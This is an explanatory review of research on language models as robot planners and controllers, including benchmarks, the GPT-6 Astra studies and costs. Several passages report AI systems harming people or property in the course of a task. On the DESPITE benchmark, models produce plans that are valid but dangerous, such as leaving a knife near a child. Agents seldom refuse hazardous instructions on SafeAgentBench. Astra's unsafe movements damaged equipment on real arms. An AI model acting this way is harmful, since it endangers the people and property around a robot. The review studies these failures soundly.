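OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers. It had a large lead on BEHAVIOR, where a task takes 14.6 actions on average and the preconditions are strict. It had no advantage on VirtualHome, where tasks are shorter and involve more objects. On BEHAVIOR, the most common fault of nearly every model was leaving out a step, often the step of opening a container before taking something out. The best models on BEHAVIOR rarely invented objects or actions.

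In transition modelling, a consistent set of rules can pass the planner test even if it describes the simulator incorrectly. GPT-4o wrote a rule for plugging things in that covered only objects with a plug, although some objects in the simulator have just a switch. A planner could still find plans with GPT-4o's rules, because the rule for switching things on didn't require them to be plugged in. When Li and colleagues combined GPT-4o's plugging rule with the correct switching rule, the planner found no plan.

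### The 2025 challenge

The same group turned the benchmark into a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* that 58 teams took part. The final test used 4,745 hidden instructions, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of 2024. The table compares the winning team, AxisTilted2, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received no special preparation.

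| Job | Gemini 2.5 Pro, BEHAVIOR | Winner, BEHAVIOR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, VirtualHome | Winner, VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation (F1) | 85.4 | 99.6 | 37.8 | 65.4 |
| Subgoal decomposition | 59.0 | 97.0 | 71.3 | 78.7 |
| Action sequencing | 72.0 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Planner success with the model's rules | 96.0 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
| Average of all four jobs | 73.4 | 98.5 | 61.2 | 81.7 |

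AxisTilted2 had GPT-5-mini write an answer, ran the official checker on it, and sent the errors back for correction, up to eight times. The team then trained small open models on the corrected answers. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters completed 98 per cent of the BEHAVIOR action-sequencing tasks. It had probably learned this simulator's rules, since a model that small is unlikely to contain more knowledge of housework than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those rules would help little in another simulator or a real kitchen.

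The second-placed team, SingaX, trained no models. It had GPT-5 turn the checker's error logs into general rules, such as opening any closed container before using it, and added them to the prompt. It then collected answers from three families of models and had another model choose the best. The third team, CtrlAct, raised its action-sequencing rate from 79 to 85 per cent just by generating more answers and picking one. Reinforcement learning made its planner worse by disturbing the order of the steps.

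Goal interpretation on VirtualHome remained the weakest result, even for the winner. Language is part of the difficulty. CtrlAct reports, for example, that "wash clothes" does not always imply that the clothes end up clean.

### Planning from camera images

A robot has to work from images rather than a perfect list of objects. In *EmbodiedBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 multimodal models on 1,128 simulated tasks that require this. Two of the four parts require only planning. EB-ALFRED uses the ALFRED household tasks with ready-made skills such as "find an apple", and EB-Habitat has the agent rearrange objects using a similar set of skills. In the other two, the model chooses small movements (EB-Navigation) or directly sets the position, rotation and grip of a robot arm (EB-Manipulation).

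| Part | Best model | Success | GPT-4o | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| EB-Habitat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| EB-Navigation | GPT-4o | 57.7% | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| EB-Manipulation | GPT-4o | 28.9% | 28.9% | 16.2% |

Removing the images hardly affected the household planning scores. The agent still received the list of possible actions and a text message after each action, including possible reasons if it failed. Without those messages, GPT-4o's success rate on the basic EB-ALFRED tasks fell by 10 percentage points. A good score on EB-ALFRED therefore doesn't show that a model can plan from camera images.

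Yang and colleagues also examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures. On EB-ALFRED, 55 per cent were planning errors, 41 per cent were errors in reasoning about what had happened so far, and only 4 per cent were perception errors. In 13 per cent of cases, the model stopped because it wrongly judged the task complete. On EB-Manipulation, a third of the failures were perception errors, even though the images had boxes drawn around the objects.

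Newer agents do much better on three of the four parts. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) reports that models able to call external tools had average success of 0.92 on EB-ALFRED, 0.77 on EB-Habitat and 0.85 on EB-Navigation. On EB-Manipulation, tools added only 0.07 on average, and some models did slightly worse with them on parts of it.

*Butter-Bench* (2025), by the company Andon Labs, tested language models as planners on a real robot instead of in a simulator, but still avoided grasping. The robot was a vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser range-finder, and the language model gave it simple commands for moving, turning and sending messages. The task was to bring butter to someone in an office, and it was divided into parts such as working out which package held the butter, noticing that the person had moved, and waiting for them to confirm that they had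 taken it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 40 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37. People who controlled the same robot averaged 95 per cent. The models did worst at planning multi-stage routes and at the social parts of the task. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its extra training for robot work apparently didn't help it find a person in an office. All these models are more than a year old, and the gap between models and people may have narrowed.

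### Kambhampati's objection

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks such scores can mislead for a more basic reason. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argue that a language model produces plausible plans by recalling and adapting text about similar tasks. A model does about the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is. A planner that guarantees an answer may have to search through many possibilities to solve a hard problem, so a language model can't be doing such a search in general.

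His evidence came mainly from formal puzzles such as stacking blocks, where only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans were correct. The rate was even lower when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with unrelated words. This change doesn't affect a classical planner, because the logic of the puzzle stays the same, but it does affect a system that relies on familiar wording.

Kambhampati also denies that a model can fix the problem by checking its own plan. Checking is a reasoning task too, so he expects models to be weak at it as well. In his remedy, LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan and an outside program tests it against explicit rules. The program reports any error and the model tries again. A plan that passes is correct according to those rules, whichever model wrote it. With up to 15 rounds of this, GPT-4 solved 82 per cent of the block problems and 70 per cent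 of a set of delivery problems.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models weaken the argument about fixed effort, because they can write out more steps for harder problems. Kambhampati's own group tested o1-preview in 2024, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary block problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. The best earlier model had solved 62.6 per cent of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. But o1-preview solved only about 24 per cent of block problems that needed at least 20 steps.

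Later models did better. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, gave 23 models tasks with formally stated rules. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp produced valid plans for 51.5 per cent of the harder tasks without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with it, though two Qwen models did worse with reasoning turned on. The tasks were short, with about five actions each, but the results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan at all. Kambhampati's narrower point, that a model's answer isn't guaranteed to be correct, still holds.

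The 2025 challenge bears on the other half of his argument. Bao and colleagues conclude that language models are weak at writing a long plan in one attempt but "exceptionally strong" at verifying plans and reflecting on errors. The winning methods only partly support this. AxisTilted2's corrections and SingaX's rules both started from the official checker's error reports, which is close to what Kambhampati recommends. SingaX relied on a model's judgement to choose among its final answers. AxisTilted2 trained a model to do the checking on VirtualHome, but the corrections used in training came from the official checker.

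### Planners and checkers outside the model

Another approach uses the language model only to translate. In LLM+P, the model turns the request into PDDL, a formal planning language descended from the notation of Shakey's planner, and a classical planner then searches for the plan. The related PDDL-Instruct method trains the model itself to produce formal plans and reaches up to 94 per cent accuracy on classical problems. The transition-modelling test measures how well a planner can work from a model's rules. The planner succeeded 89 per cent of the time with o1-preview's rules on BEHAVIOR and 99 per cent with those of the 2025 winner.

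However, a planner can't correct a wrong translation. If the formal goal puts the chicken on the bare table, the planner will produce a valid plan for putting it there. The low scores for goal interpretation on VirtualHome are therefore a bigger problem for this approach than any weakness in search.

In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) keep the language model as the planner and check its plans with a small symbolic filter. The filter, about 250 lines of ordinary code, tracks where the robot has gone, what it has found, what it is holding, what is open and what is switched on. A "pick" action passes only if the robot has found the object and its hand is empty. If a plan takes a potato from a closed refrigerator, the filter blocks the step and returns the reason, and the model rewrites only the rest of that subgoal.

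The filter checks a plan in 0.008 milliseconds without calling a model. In the AI2-THOR simulator, it raised the share of steps that ran successfully by up to 11 percentage points, and it helped every planner Bui and colleagues tried. The simulator, not the filter, judged whether each step had worked. When the researchers made steps fail on purpose, SAGE recovered as reliably as systems that rewrote the whole plan, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the language model.

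On the standard set of 75 tasks, though, SAGE only tied with good planners that had no such filter. All the strong methods solved the same 52 per cent of the cases, so more than half of the test did not distinguish them. When the team combined several goals into one task, SAGE completed 6 to 23 percentage points more of the goals than the strongest competitor. These figures are based on the plans, not on the simulator's own test of finished tasks, which the team found unreliable because it accepted only 8 per cent of plans already known to be correct.

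Like ProgPrompt's assertions, such a filter works only if the robot can detect what has changed, for instance that it has dropped the potato. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests from October 2026 in which GPT-6 Astra also moved the robot. The model often had trouble checking whether a physical action had succeeded and tracking its progress on long tasks.

### How much the language component contributes

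Most published systems report a success rate for the whole robot, which doesn't show how much the language model contributed. In their August 2026 audit of 105 papers, Guo and colleagues examined what each paper used language for and whether its experiments supported that use. In 68 of the papers, language helped choose or arrange the robot's skills, usually alongside other roles.

The evidence is better than one might expect on the narrow question of whether language plays the role claimed for it. In 85 papers (81 per cent), a matched comparison separated that role from its main rival explanation. SayCan's comparison of PaLM with FLAN is broadly of this kind, since only the language model changed. In 76 papers, the researchers checked the language content against the scene or the robot's physical limits.

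Such a comparison shows that a component made a difference, but not that it explains the whole result. In the robot model CogACT, for example, changing the part that generates movement substantially changed the success rate, even though the vision-language model stayed the same. Guo and colleagues also object when researchers treat a readable plan as proof that the plan is correct or that the robot used it. The system ViLaIn can produce a formal problem that a planner solves, without any evidence that the objects and starting conditions match the real scene. Statler can update its record of the world because the robot attempted an action, without observing whether the action succeeded.

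One author led the coding of the papers, and the team did not choose them as a representative sample, so the 81 per cent is a rough figure for these papers and not an estimate for the whole field. The audit relied on what the papers reported and did not reproduce any of the experiments.

### Plans that work and do harm

A plan can satisfy every rule in a checker and still be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that is holding a knife and is told, "Place down the knife, a child is nearby." Putting it on the table completes the task but leaves the knife within the child's reach. In a safe plan, the robot opens a drawer, puts the knife inside and closes the drawer.

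Their benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks of this kind. The team drew on household benchmarks including ALFRED and BEHAVIOR-1K, a database of social norms, and records of injuries treated in US emergency departments. A language model turned this material into formal tasks. Planning software checked that each task had both a safe and an unsafe solution, and people then rejected about a third of the tasks that passed. The dangers include burns, collisions and electric shocks, as well as breaches of privacy and good manners, such as interrupting a church service to make a delivery.

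The planner receives the rules, the goal and facts such as "a child is near the table". It doesn't receive the list of which actions are dangerous in which circumstances. A program applies that list afterwards, so the verdict does not depend on another model's opinion. Zhang and colleagues measured three rates:

- F, feasibility, is the share of tasks for which the plan reaches the goal.
- S, safety, is the share for which it reaches the goal and triggers no danger.
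- SI, safety intention, is the share for which the plan triggers no danger, whether or not it would work. To measure it, the program pretends that each action's preconditions hold.

The main test used 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found hard.

| Model | Valid plans (F) | Plans that avoid danger (SI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
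| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the best planner, failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4 per cent of the tasks but produced a dangerous one for 28 to 29 per cent. Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size went with 26.8 more percentage points of feasibility and only 4.5 more of safety intention. Across all 23 models, the three rates are related in a simple way:

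S ≈ F × SI

For GPT-5, 0.995 × 0.814 gives 0.81, which matches the measured rate. By this formula, larger open models complete more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans work, not because they avoid danger much better. Better planning can also increase the number of harmful plans a robot could carry out. With reasoning on, DeepSeek's valid plans rose by 47.8 points and its safe plans by 37.4, so the share of plans that were valid but dangerous grew by about 10 points, from roughly 33 to 43 per cent.

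Three reasoning models from OpenAI and Google scored 71 to 81 per cent on safety intention, well above the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran without reasoning, scored 50.3 per cent. Reasoning alone can't account for the gap, because DeepSeek also reasons but scored below 57 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods explain it, but the companies publish too little to confirm this.

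Longer tasks mainly made valid plans harder to find, while tasks whose safe solution needed extra steps mainly made danger harder to avoid. Social dangers were especially easy to miss, perhaps because no sensor detects a breach of privacy. Adding up to 64 useless actions to a task left GPT-5-mini's planning almost perfect but lowered its rate of safe plans by 22.9 points.

These rates don't estimate how often a household robot would hurt someone, because every task contains a danger and the main set consists of difficult tasks. The team accessed the commercial models in November 2025, and newer ones may avoid more of the dangers. But the test was easier than real use in one respect, because the relevant fact was always in the text, whereas a real robot would first have to notice the child. A filter like SAGE's could block the knife plan if someone had written a rule about knives and children,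 but it is hard to write such rules for everything that can go wrong in a home.

*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents refuse unsafe household instructions. It has 750 tasks in AI2-THOR, some hazardous and some harmless for comparison, and covers ten kinds of hazard, including fire and electric shock. The most cautious agent refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks with detailed instructions. Replacing the language model inside an agent made little difference.

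## GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

Tests of planning leave the movements to a simulator or other software. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that takes images as well as text, and within weeks several research groups had it choose a robot's movements too. Without training it further, they described the robot in the prompt, sent camera images and had the model answer with gripper positions.

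Earlier general models had rarely managed this. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a chat model with no robotics training could, on a good run, pick a plate off a counter and set it on a stove. No frontier model could control a humanoid robot without a pretrained policy. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one of the first studies of Astra, notes that the models in Anthropic's tests had a success rate of at most 5.5 per cent on a set of 40 simulated tasks.

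### One control cycle

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra in RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks for a robot with two arms. Their software repeats four steps:

1. It sends the model three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist, together with the position and angle of both grippers and the angles of the arm joints.
2. The model replies with a target for one or both grippers, in metres and degrees, and a short note giving its reason. Any value it leaves out stays the same.
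3. Conventional software works out the joint angles, plans a path and sends the arm 25 commands a second. If the arm can't reach the target, it stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. The software takes new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from the target, and the model chooses again.

In one attempt to pick up scissors, Astra wrote in its note that the gripper had closed on them instead of shutting fully. It raised the gripper a few millimetres to test the grip, then lifted the scissors clear of the table. The attempt took 19 of the 100 model calls allowed.

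Astra received no depth measurements or object coordinates, so it had to judge distances from ordinary images. It had no ready-made skills for picking up or putting down objects, because these would have solved part of the task outside the model. Code as Policies, by contrast, gave its programs an object detector and a pick-and-place function.

### Results on RoboDojo

Zhang and colleagues ran each task 50 times, 2,100 attempts in all, and compared the results with the 40 trained policies on RoboDojo's public leaderboard. They also tested OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 the same way, and DeepSeek-Flash with ten attempts per task. The table shows some of the success rates.

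| Controller | Average | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.48% | 30.50% | 4.00% | 8.25% | 38.67% | 31.00% |
| DM0.5, best trained policy | 19.34% | 10.95% | 16.75% | 19.50% | 47.44% | 2.08% |
| GalaxeaVLA | 14.88% | 12.83% | 20.42% | 32.25% | 7.33% | 1.58% |
| π0.5 | 6.91% | 8.17% | 5.50% | 14.67% | 4.56% | 1.67% |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.92% | 1.67% | 0% | 0% | 1.67% | 6.25% |
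| GPT-5.5 | 0.88% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.67% | 2.75% |

Astra had the highest average, but DM0.5 beat it on precision, long tasks and memory. The average weights the five task groups equally, and RoboDojo provides no demonstrations of the open-ended tasks, so the trained policies had little to imitate there. Without the open-ended group, DM0.5 would average 23.7 per cent and Astra 20.4 per cent.

Astra did best on tasks that depend on understanding the goal. It arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.7 per cent for the best trained policy. It never completed a mahjong task that GalaxeaVLA completed 90 per cent of the time, although Astra chose the right tile in at least one attempt. It built a tower in 2 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent for the best policy. In one failed attempt, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching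 for the next one.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, measured Astra at 26.92 per cent on RoboDojo with different software around the model. They then built a set of tasks that are easy to understand but need exact alignment and combined turning and sliding movements, and Astra completed 11.1 per cent of them.

The RoboDojo comparison is not entirely even, because the prompt gave the language models a description of each task and its scoring stages, which the trained policies did not have. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether Astra's training data included material about the benchmark. On the other hand, images without depth and a single type of movement command may explain some of the failures on precise tasks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash used the same prompt and control software as Astra, so these can't account for its lead over them.

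Some newer models can also control a robot, but the results vary a lot. *ManipScope* (2026) tested five models on 48 simulated scenes, with five attempts per scene. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of its 240 attempts, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, did better on some scenes and worse on others. It put a box of tea in a skillet five times, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra, but put a cup on a pad only once, compared with four times. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 lifted a pot onto its pad, in two of its five attempts. With so few attempts per scene, the differences on individual scenes could easily be chance.

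### Correcting errors during an attempt

Zhang and colleagues also disturbed the robot's cameras and movements without telling Astra. They used eight scenes in which Astra had already picked up the right object, so its success rate could not rise.

| Disturbance | Successes |
|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 |
| All images upside down | 8 of 8 |
| All images mirrored | 6 of 8 |
| No head camera | 6 of 8 |
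| Forward, sideways and upward directions reversed | 4 of 8 |
| Every movement off by about 10 centimetres at random | 3 of 8 |
| Only the right wrist camera | 3 of 8 |

With the directions reversed, Astra's fourth command in one attempt moved the gripper the wrong way. The next image showed the near edge of the table, and Astra wrote that it had mixed up forward and back. It sent the gripper back across the table and eventually picked up the object. Astra may not have worked out the whole change unaided, because the prompt's list of permitted positions also had reversed signs, which gave it a clue. Zhang and colleagues did not put a trained policy through the same disturbances, so the test can't show whether Astra adapts better than a trained policy.

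Such corrections require the model to recognise that something has gone wrong. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra concluded that a mug was hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in an image, but the peg had not gone through the handle. In another attempt, after putting away a laptop and hanging up a pair of headphones, it went back to adjust an earcup and pulled the headphones off their stand.

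Other models also have trouble judging whether a robot has completed a task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical machines, cites a test of 13 detectors based on vision-language models. The best had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Demonstrations in the prompt

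Astra did worse when its prompt included a demonstration, although researchers had expected that one might help because trained policies learn from demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues showed it the same task with the objects in different places. Across 340 matched attempts, success fell from 22.9 per cent without a demonstration to 17.9 per cent with one given as images and gripper positions, and to 12.9 per cent with one described in words. Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene. Or it may have already understood the task and struggled with the movements, which an example did little to improve.

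Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence? used demonstrations more thoroughly, and they helped. Before the test, Astra studied the training demonstrations for a task and wrote a package of files for its own use. It chose what to keep, but the packages for different benchmarks had much the same contents:

- written guidance on the goal and the order of the steps
- recorded movements and grasps
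- images of what a good grasp or a finished step looks like
- programs that find a suitable recorded movement and adapt it
- checks for success and instructions for recovering from common errors
- details of the robot and the source of each record

The researchers then froze the package. Each attempt began in a new session, with access to the package but not to earlier attempts. In one task, putting a ball in a box, Astra used the recorded arm positions but adjusted them for a table that was 4 to 5 centimetres higher or lower than in the demonstration.

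Packages raised success from 70.8 to 90.8 per cent on four humanoid tasks and from about 16 to 30 per cent in RoboDojo. They worked best when the test closely resembled the demonstrations, and much less well on unfamiliar tasks. A package leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it serves much the same purpose as training a policy for a particular task and needs the same demonstrations.

*VICTR* (2026), which develops a way for VLAs to use demonstrations in the prompt, also tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. The demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5, and Astra was limited mainly by physical execution. *VICTR* suggests that Astra might gain more from a record of its own attempts in the same room that notes which ones worked.

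### Ten times as many steps

The second change in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* was to allow up to ten times the usual number of movement steps. Astra often detects a failed grasp and tries again, but the usual limit stops it before it can finish. With packages and the longer limit, its success rate on RoboDojo roughly tripled to 81.9 per cent. About three-quarters of the attempts that were unfinished at the usual limit now succeeded. On DexJoCo, a test of robot hands with several fingers, Astra reached 87.3 per cent.

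These figures show what Astra can do with extra time, but they are not comparable with the published results of other systems, which had the normal limit. Trained policies might also gain from extra steps, though probably less if they repeat the same failed movement. A submission that combined packages with help from π0.5 scored 49.17 per cent on the RoboDojo leaderboard.

More steps help only if the robot can still recover from its mistakes. In one attempt, Astra tipped over a cup and spilled the liquid onto the table. It set the cup upright and resumed pouring, but could not put the spilled liquid back. The higher step limit also helped little on long navigation tasks, in which Astra sometimes lost track of its plan and wandered.

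### Direct control and hybrid control

Astra's weakness in precise movement suggests pairing it with a policy that moves well. The robotics company Galbot compared three arrangements in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). In direct control, Astra chose every target. In hybrid control, π0.5 proposed the next 50 steps, and Astra either ran the first 1 to 15 of them or substituted 1 to 5 steps of its own. In the third arrangement, π0.5 controlled the robot alone.

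| Test | π0.5 alone | Direct control | Hybrid control |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten tasks | about 16%, from published results | 13 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| RoboLab, ten tasks | 18 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| RoboCasa365, 15 kitchen tasks | 17 of 75 | 25 of 75 | 29 of 75 |

In the RoboDojo runs, π0.5 supplied 85.6 per cent of the steps the arm carried out and Astra 14.4 per cent. Even so, the combination succeeded about three times as often as π0.5 alone had on a similar mixture of tasks. Hybrid control was much better than direct control at folding clothes, building a tower and putting bottles in a bin, but direct control was better on two sorting tasks.

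In RoboLab, Astra did better on its own. Most of the ten tasks involve one arm picking up a named object and putting it somewhere, and π0.5 had no training on them, so its proposals were often poor. Astra has not solved RoboLab, despite the 98 per cent success rate. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that it led the other systems on a larger set of RoboLab tasks, but with only moderate success.

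Results in the kitchen tests again depended on the policy's training. On step combinations that π0.5 had seen in training, hybrid control succeeded in 7 of 25 attempts and direct control in 4. On new combinations, direct control succeeded in 14 of 25 attempts, hybrid control in 9, and π0.5 alone in 1. The difference between direct and hybrid control over all 75 attempts is small enough to be due to chance. π0.5 sometimes did better without Astra. It set a mug at the coffee machine in three of five attempts on its own, but never did so under direct or hybrid control.

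### What a planner adds by itself

In both studies, Astra could change the arm's movements, unlike SayCan's language model or a planner that only writes subtasks for a VLA. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested how much this ability matters, using a version of π0.5 trained on RoboDojo.

| Arrangement on RoboDojo | Success | Astra tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
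| Astra names subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.83% | 0.39 |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.56 |
| Astra reviews every action π0.5 proposes | 23.61% | 7.66 |
| Astra reviews four proposed actions at a time | 25.83% | 2.80 |
| Astra alone, with a demonstration package | 29.67% | 9.57 |
| Astra reviews proposed actions, with a package | 54.17% | 19.34 |

Having Astra give subgoals to π0.5 brought no improvement. Astra is a far better planner than the models SayCan used, but when it could only name the next step, the result still depended on whether π0.5 could do that step, and usually it could not. When Astra saw the proposed movements and could reject or change them, the success rate was more than four times as high as with subgoals alone.

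This suggests that a pure planner helps little on tasks where the movement is the hard part, but it doesn't show that planning is useless. RoboDojo's tasks mostly take place on one table, and π0.5 had already trained on them, so it may have needed little help choosing the next step. It may also have handled Astra's subgoals badly because they were worded differently from its training instructions. Google DeepMind's orchestrator did help on long tasks, but the VLA under it could carry out many of the steps. A better planner helps most when the policy beneath it is reliable and the hard part is choosing what to do.

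Reviewing four actions at a time used about a third as many tokens as reviewing each one separately, and gave slightly better results. The best arrangement used almost seven times as many tokens as reviewing four at a time.

Astra's success also depended on the form of its commands. When it set joint angles instead of gripper positions, its success rate without π0.5 fell from 15.56 to 9.72 per cent. When it could choose between one and four movements per call, the rate rose to 20 per cent and token use fell by more than half. When it had to make four movements per call, the rate was 11.39 per cent, probably because the arm kept moving after a mistake.

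### Fingers and legs

A two-fingered gripper only opens and closes, but turning an object within a hand requires some fingers to let go and move while the others keep hold. The Galbot Team started Astra with an object already in a simulated hand and compared it with policies trained by reinforcement learning for that one task. The trained policy kept a turning cylinder at the right angle 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for Astra. Neither dropped a box-shaped object, but Astra turned it too slowly. Astra could hold an object but seldom rearranged its fingers.

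On ten tasks that also required picking things up with such hands, π0.5 scored 44.2 out of 100 for partial completion, Astra alone scored 16.6, and the two together scored 61.6. In the combined system, Astra supplied about 12 per cent of the steps, mostly after a missed grasp or a dropped object.

Astra did even worse at walking. The Galbot Team had it specify a humanoid's whole-body motion half a second at a time, and a separate trained controller then tried to follow that motion. Each half-second takes 1,625 numbers, which cover the speed, tilt and height of the body and the position and speed of 29 joints, and all of them must fit together. Astra had five attempts at one obstacle course, with notes on the earlier ones. The robot fell on the first attempt. On the last, for which Astra also had a recorded walking motion as an example, the robot stayed upright for 30 seconds but ended 6.5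 metres from the goal, before the main obstacles. A specialised planner finished the course in about 13 seconds.

Astra did much better when another system handled balance. On HumanoidBench, a set of 30 simulated tasks, it chose walking speeds or positions for the hands and hips, and pretrained controllers moved the body. It outscored three reinforcement-learning methods on 13 of the tasks, although it received exact information from the simulator and guidance on each task. It failed to get through a door, and in some tasks it lost hold of the object.

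### Finding the way

Navigation needs little precision, and it was Astra's strongest area in the Galbot Team's tests. The model received one forward-facing image and chose 25-centimetre steps and 30-degree turns, without a map or a position sensor. The table gives the share of 50 attempts that ended at the goal, with SPL, which also accounts for route length, in brackets.

| Task | Astra | LightNav-0, a trained policy |
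|---|---|---|
| Follow a written route, R2R | 78% (0.65) | 58% (0.54) |
| Follow a written route, RxR | 92% (0.77) | 72% (0.64) |
| Find a kind of object, MP3D buildings | 56% (0.22) | 20% (0.08) |
| Find a kind of object, HM3D buildings | 82% (0.44) | 66% (0.38) |

LightNav-0 used Astra's camera settings instead of its own, which may have lowered its scores. Both systems took long detours when searching for an object, and Astra used up all 500 steps in ten of the 50 searches in the MP3D buildings. Unlike the agent trained in Habitat, Astra needed neither billions of practice steps nor a position sensor. However, its route-following target was easier to reach, because stopping within 3 metres counted as success.

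### Real robots

Zhang and colleagues began a test on real robot arms but stopped it after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe movements and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. One of the 33 trials they kept was a full success, but those trials were only a selection from around the safety stop, so they don't give a reliable success rate. Zhou and colleagues measured a 40 per cent success rate on their own real robot, where Astra reliably picked and placed simple objects but failed some precise tasks every time.

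*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes the broadest test, which used eight robots, including single arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Astra was given no demonstrations, only written information about the robot and sometimes advice on the task. Trials normally lasted up to an hour, and an operator held an emergency stop.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
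| Folding cloth, one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Moving through rooms to find something, one wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug, three robots | 0 of 11 |

The results for rigid objects matched those in simulation. Images leave out information about contact, which plug insertion depends on in the last few millimetres. The coding agent in ACE-CaP-0 wrote a program that plugged in a charger, but only after practising on the real robot with a person's advice and demonstrations.

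Astra also moved its cameras to get a better view. When a gripper held a flower above a vase, it blocked its wrist camera's view of the opening. Astra dropped the flower beside the vase when it had only one arm, but with two it pointed the free arm's camera at the opening and then put the flower in. People who record demonstrations can usually see the scene directly, so trained policies rarely learn to move their cameras this way. Zhang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in simulation, where the prompt advised it.

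Extra attempts, which helped a lot in simulation, were often impossible on real hardware. A gripper touching the table could trigger a protective stop. On another robot, the finger motors reached 62 °C during repeated grasps, which ended the attempt. Human help also made a large difference. With the same hands, Astra failed all three of its grasp attempts, then succeeded in all three after a person wrote basic grasp movements for it.

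### Time and tokens for one task

The walking test is the clearest case of the delay. The last attempt lasted 30 seconds in the simulated world and needed 250 calls to Astra, each taking 39.86 seconds on average:

250 × 39.86 s = 9,965 s, or about 2 hours 46 minutes

Each call to Astra produced only 0.12 seconds of movement and took about 330 times that long. The specialised planner needed about 0.08 seconds per call. The simulator paused the physics during each call, but a real humanoid would have fallen over during the first one unless another controller kept it balanced.

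Delay matters less in tabletop tasks, because a block stays where it is while the model computes. Even so, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that an average RoboDojo attempt at the standard step limit took 55 minutes of computing for between 8 and 76 seconds of movement. With ten times the step limit, the average was more than three hours. On the real humanoid, Astra spent about 90 per cent of each run computing, and one manipulation trial took over an hour.

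The token counts are also large, since each call sends the growing history of the attempt again. In the Galbot Team's 50 RoboDojo attempts, direct control used 1,132 million tokens and hybrid control 625 million. Some 97 to 98 per cent were cached input, which the provider had processed in an earlier call. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* uses a rule of thumb of one dollar per million tokens for this kind of mixture. By that rule, an attempt costs about $23 with direct control and $12 with hybrid control. Since many attempts fail, each success costs more, about $87 with direct control and $26 with hybrid control.

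Leaving the movement to π0.5 does not always reduce the number of calls to Astra. In the kitchen tests, hybrid control made 8,941 calls and direct control made 7,910, because Astra still had to review what π0.5 proposed. Faster models will reduce the delay. Fewer reviews would reduce the cost, but the reviews also produced the gains.

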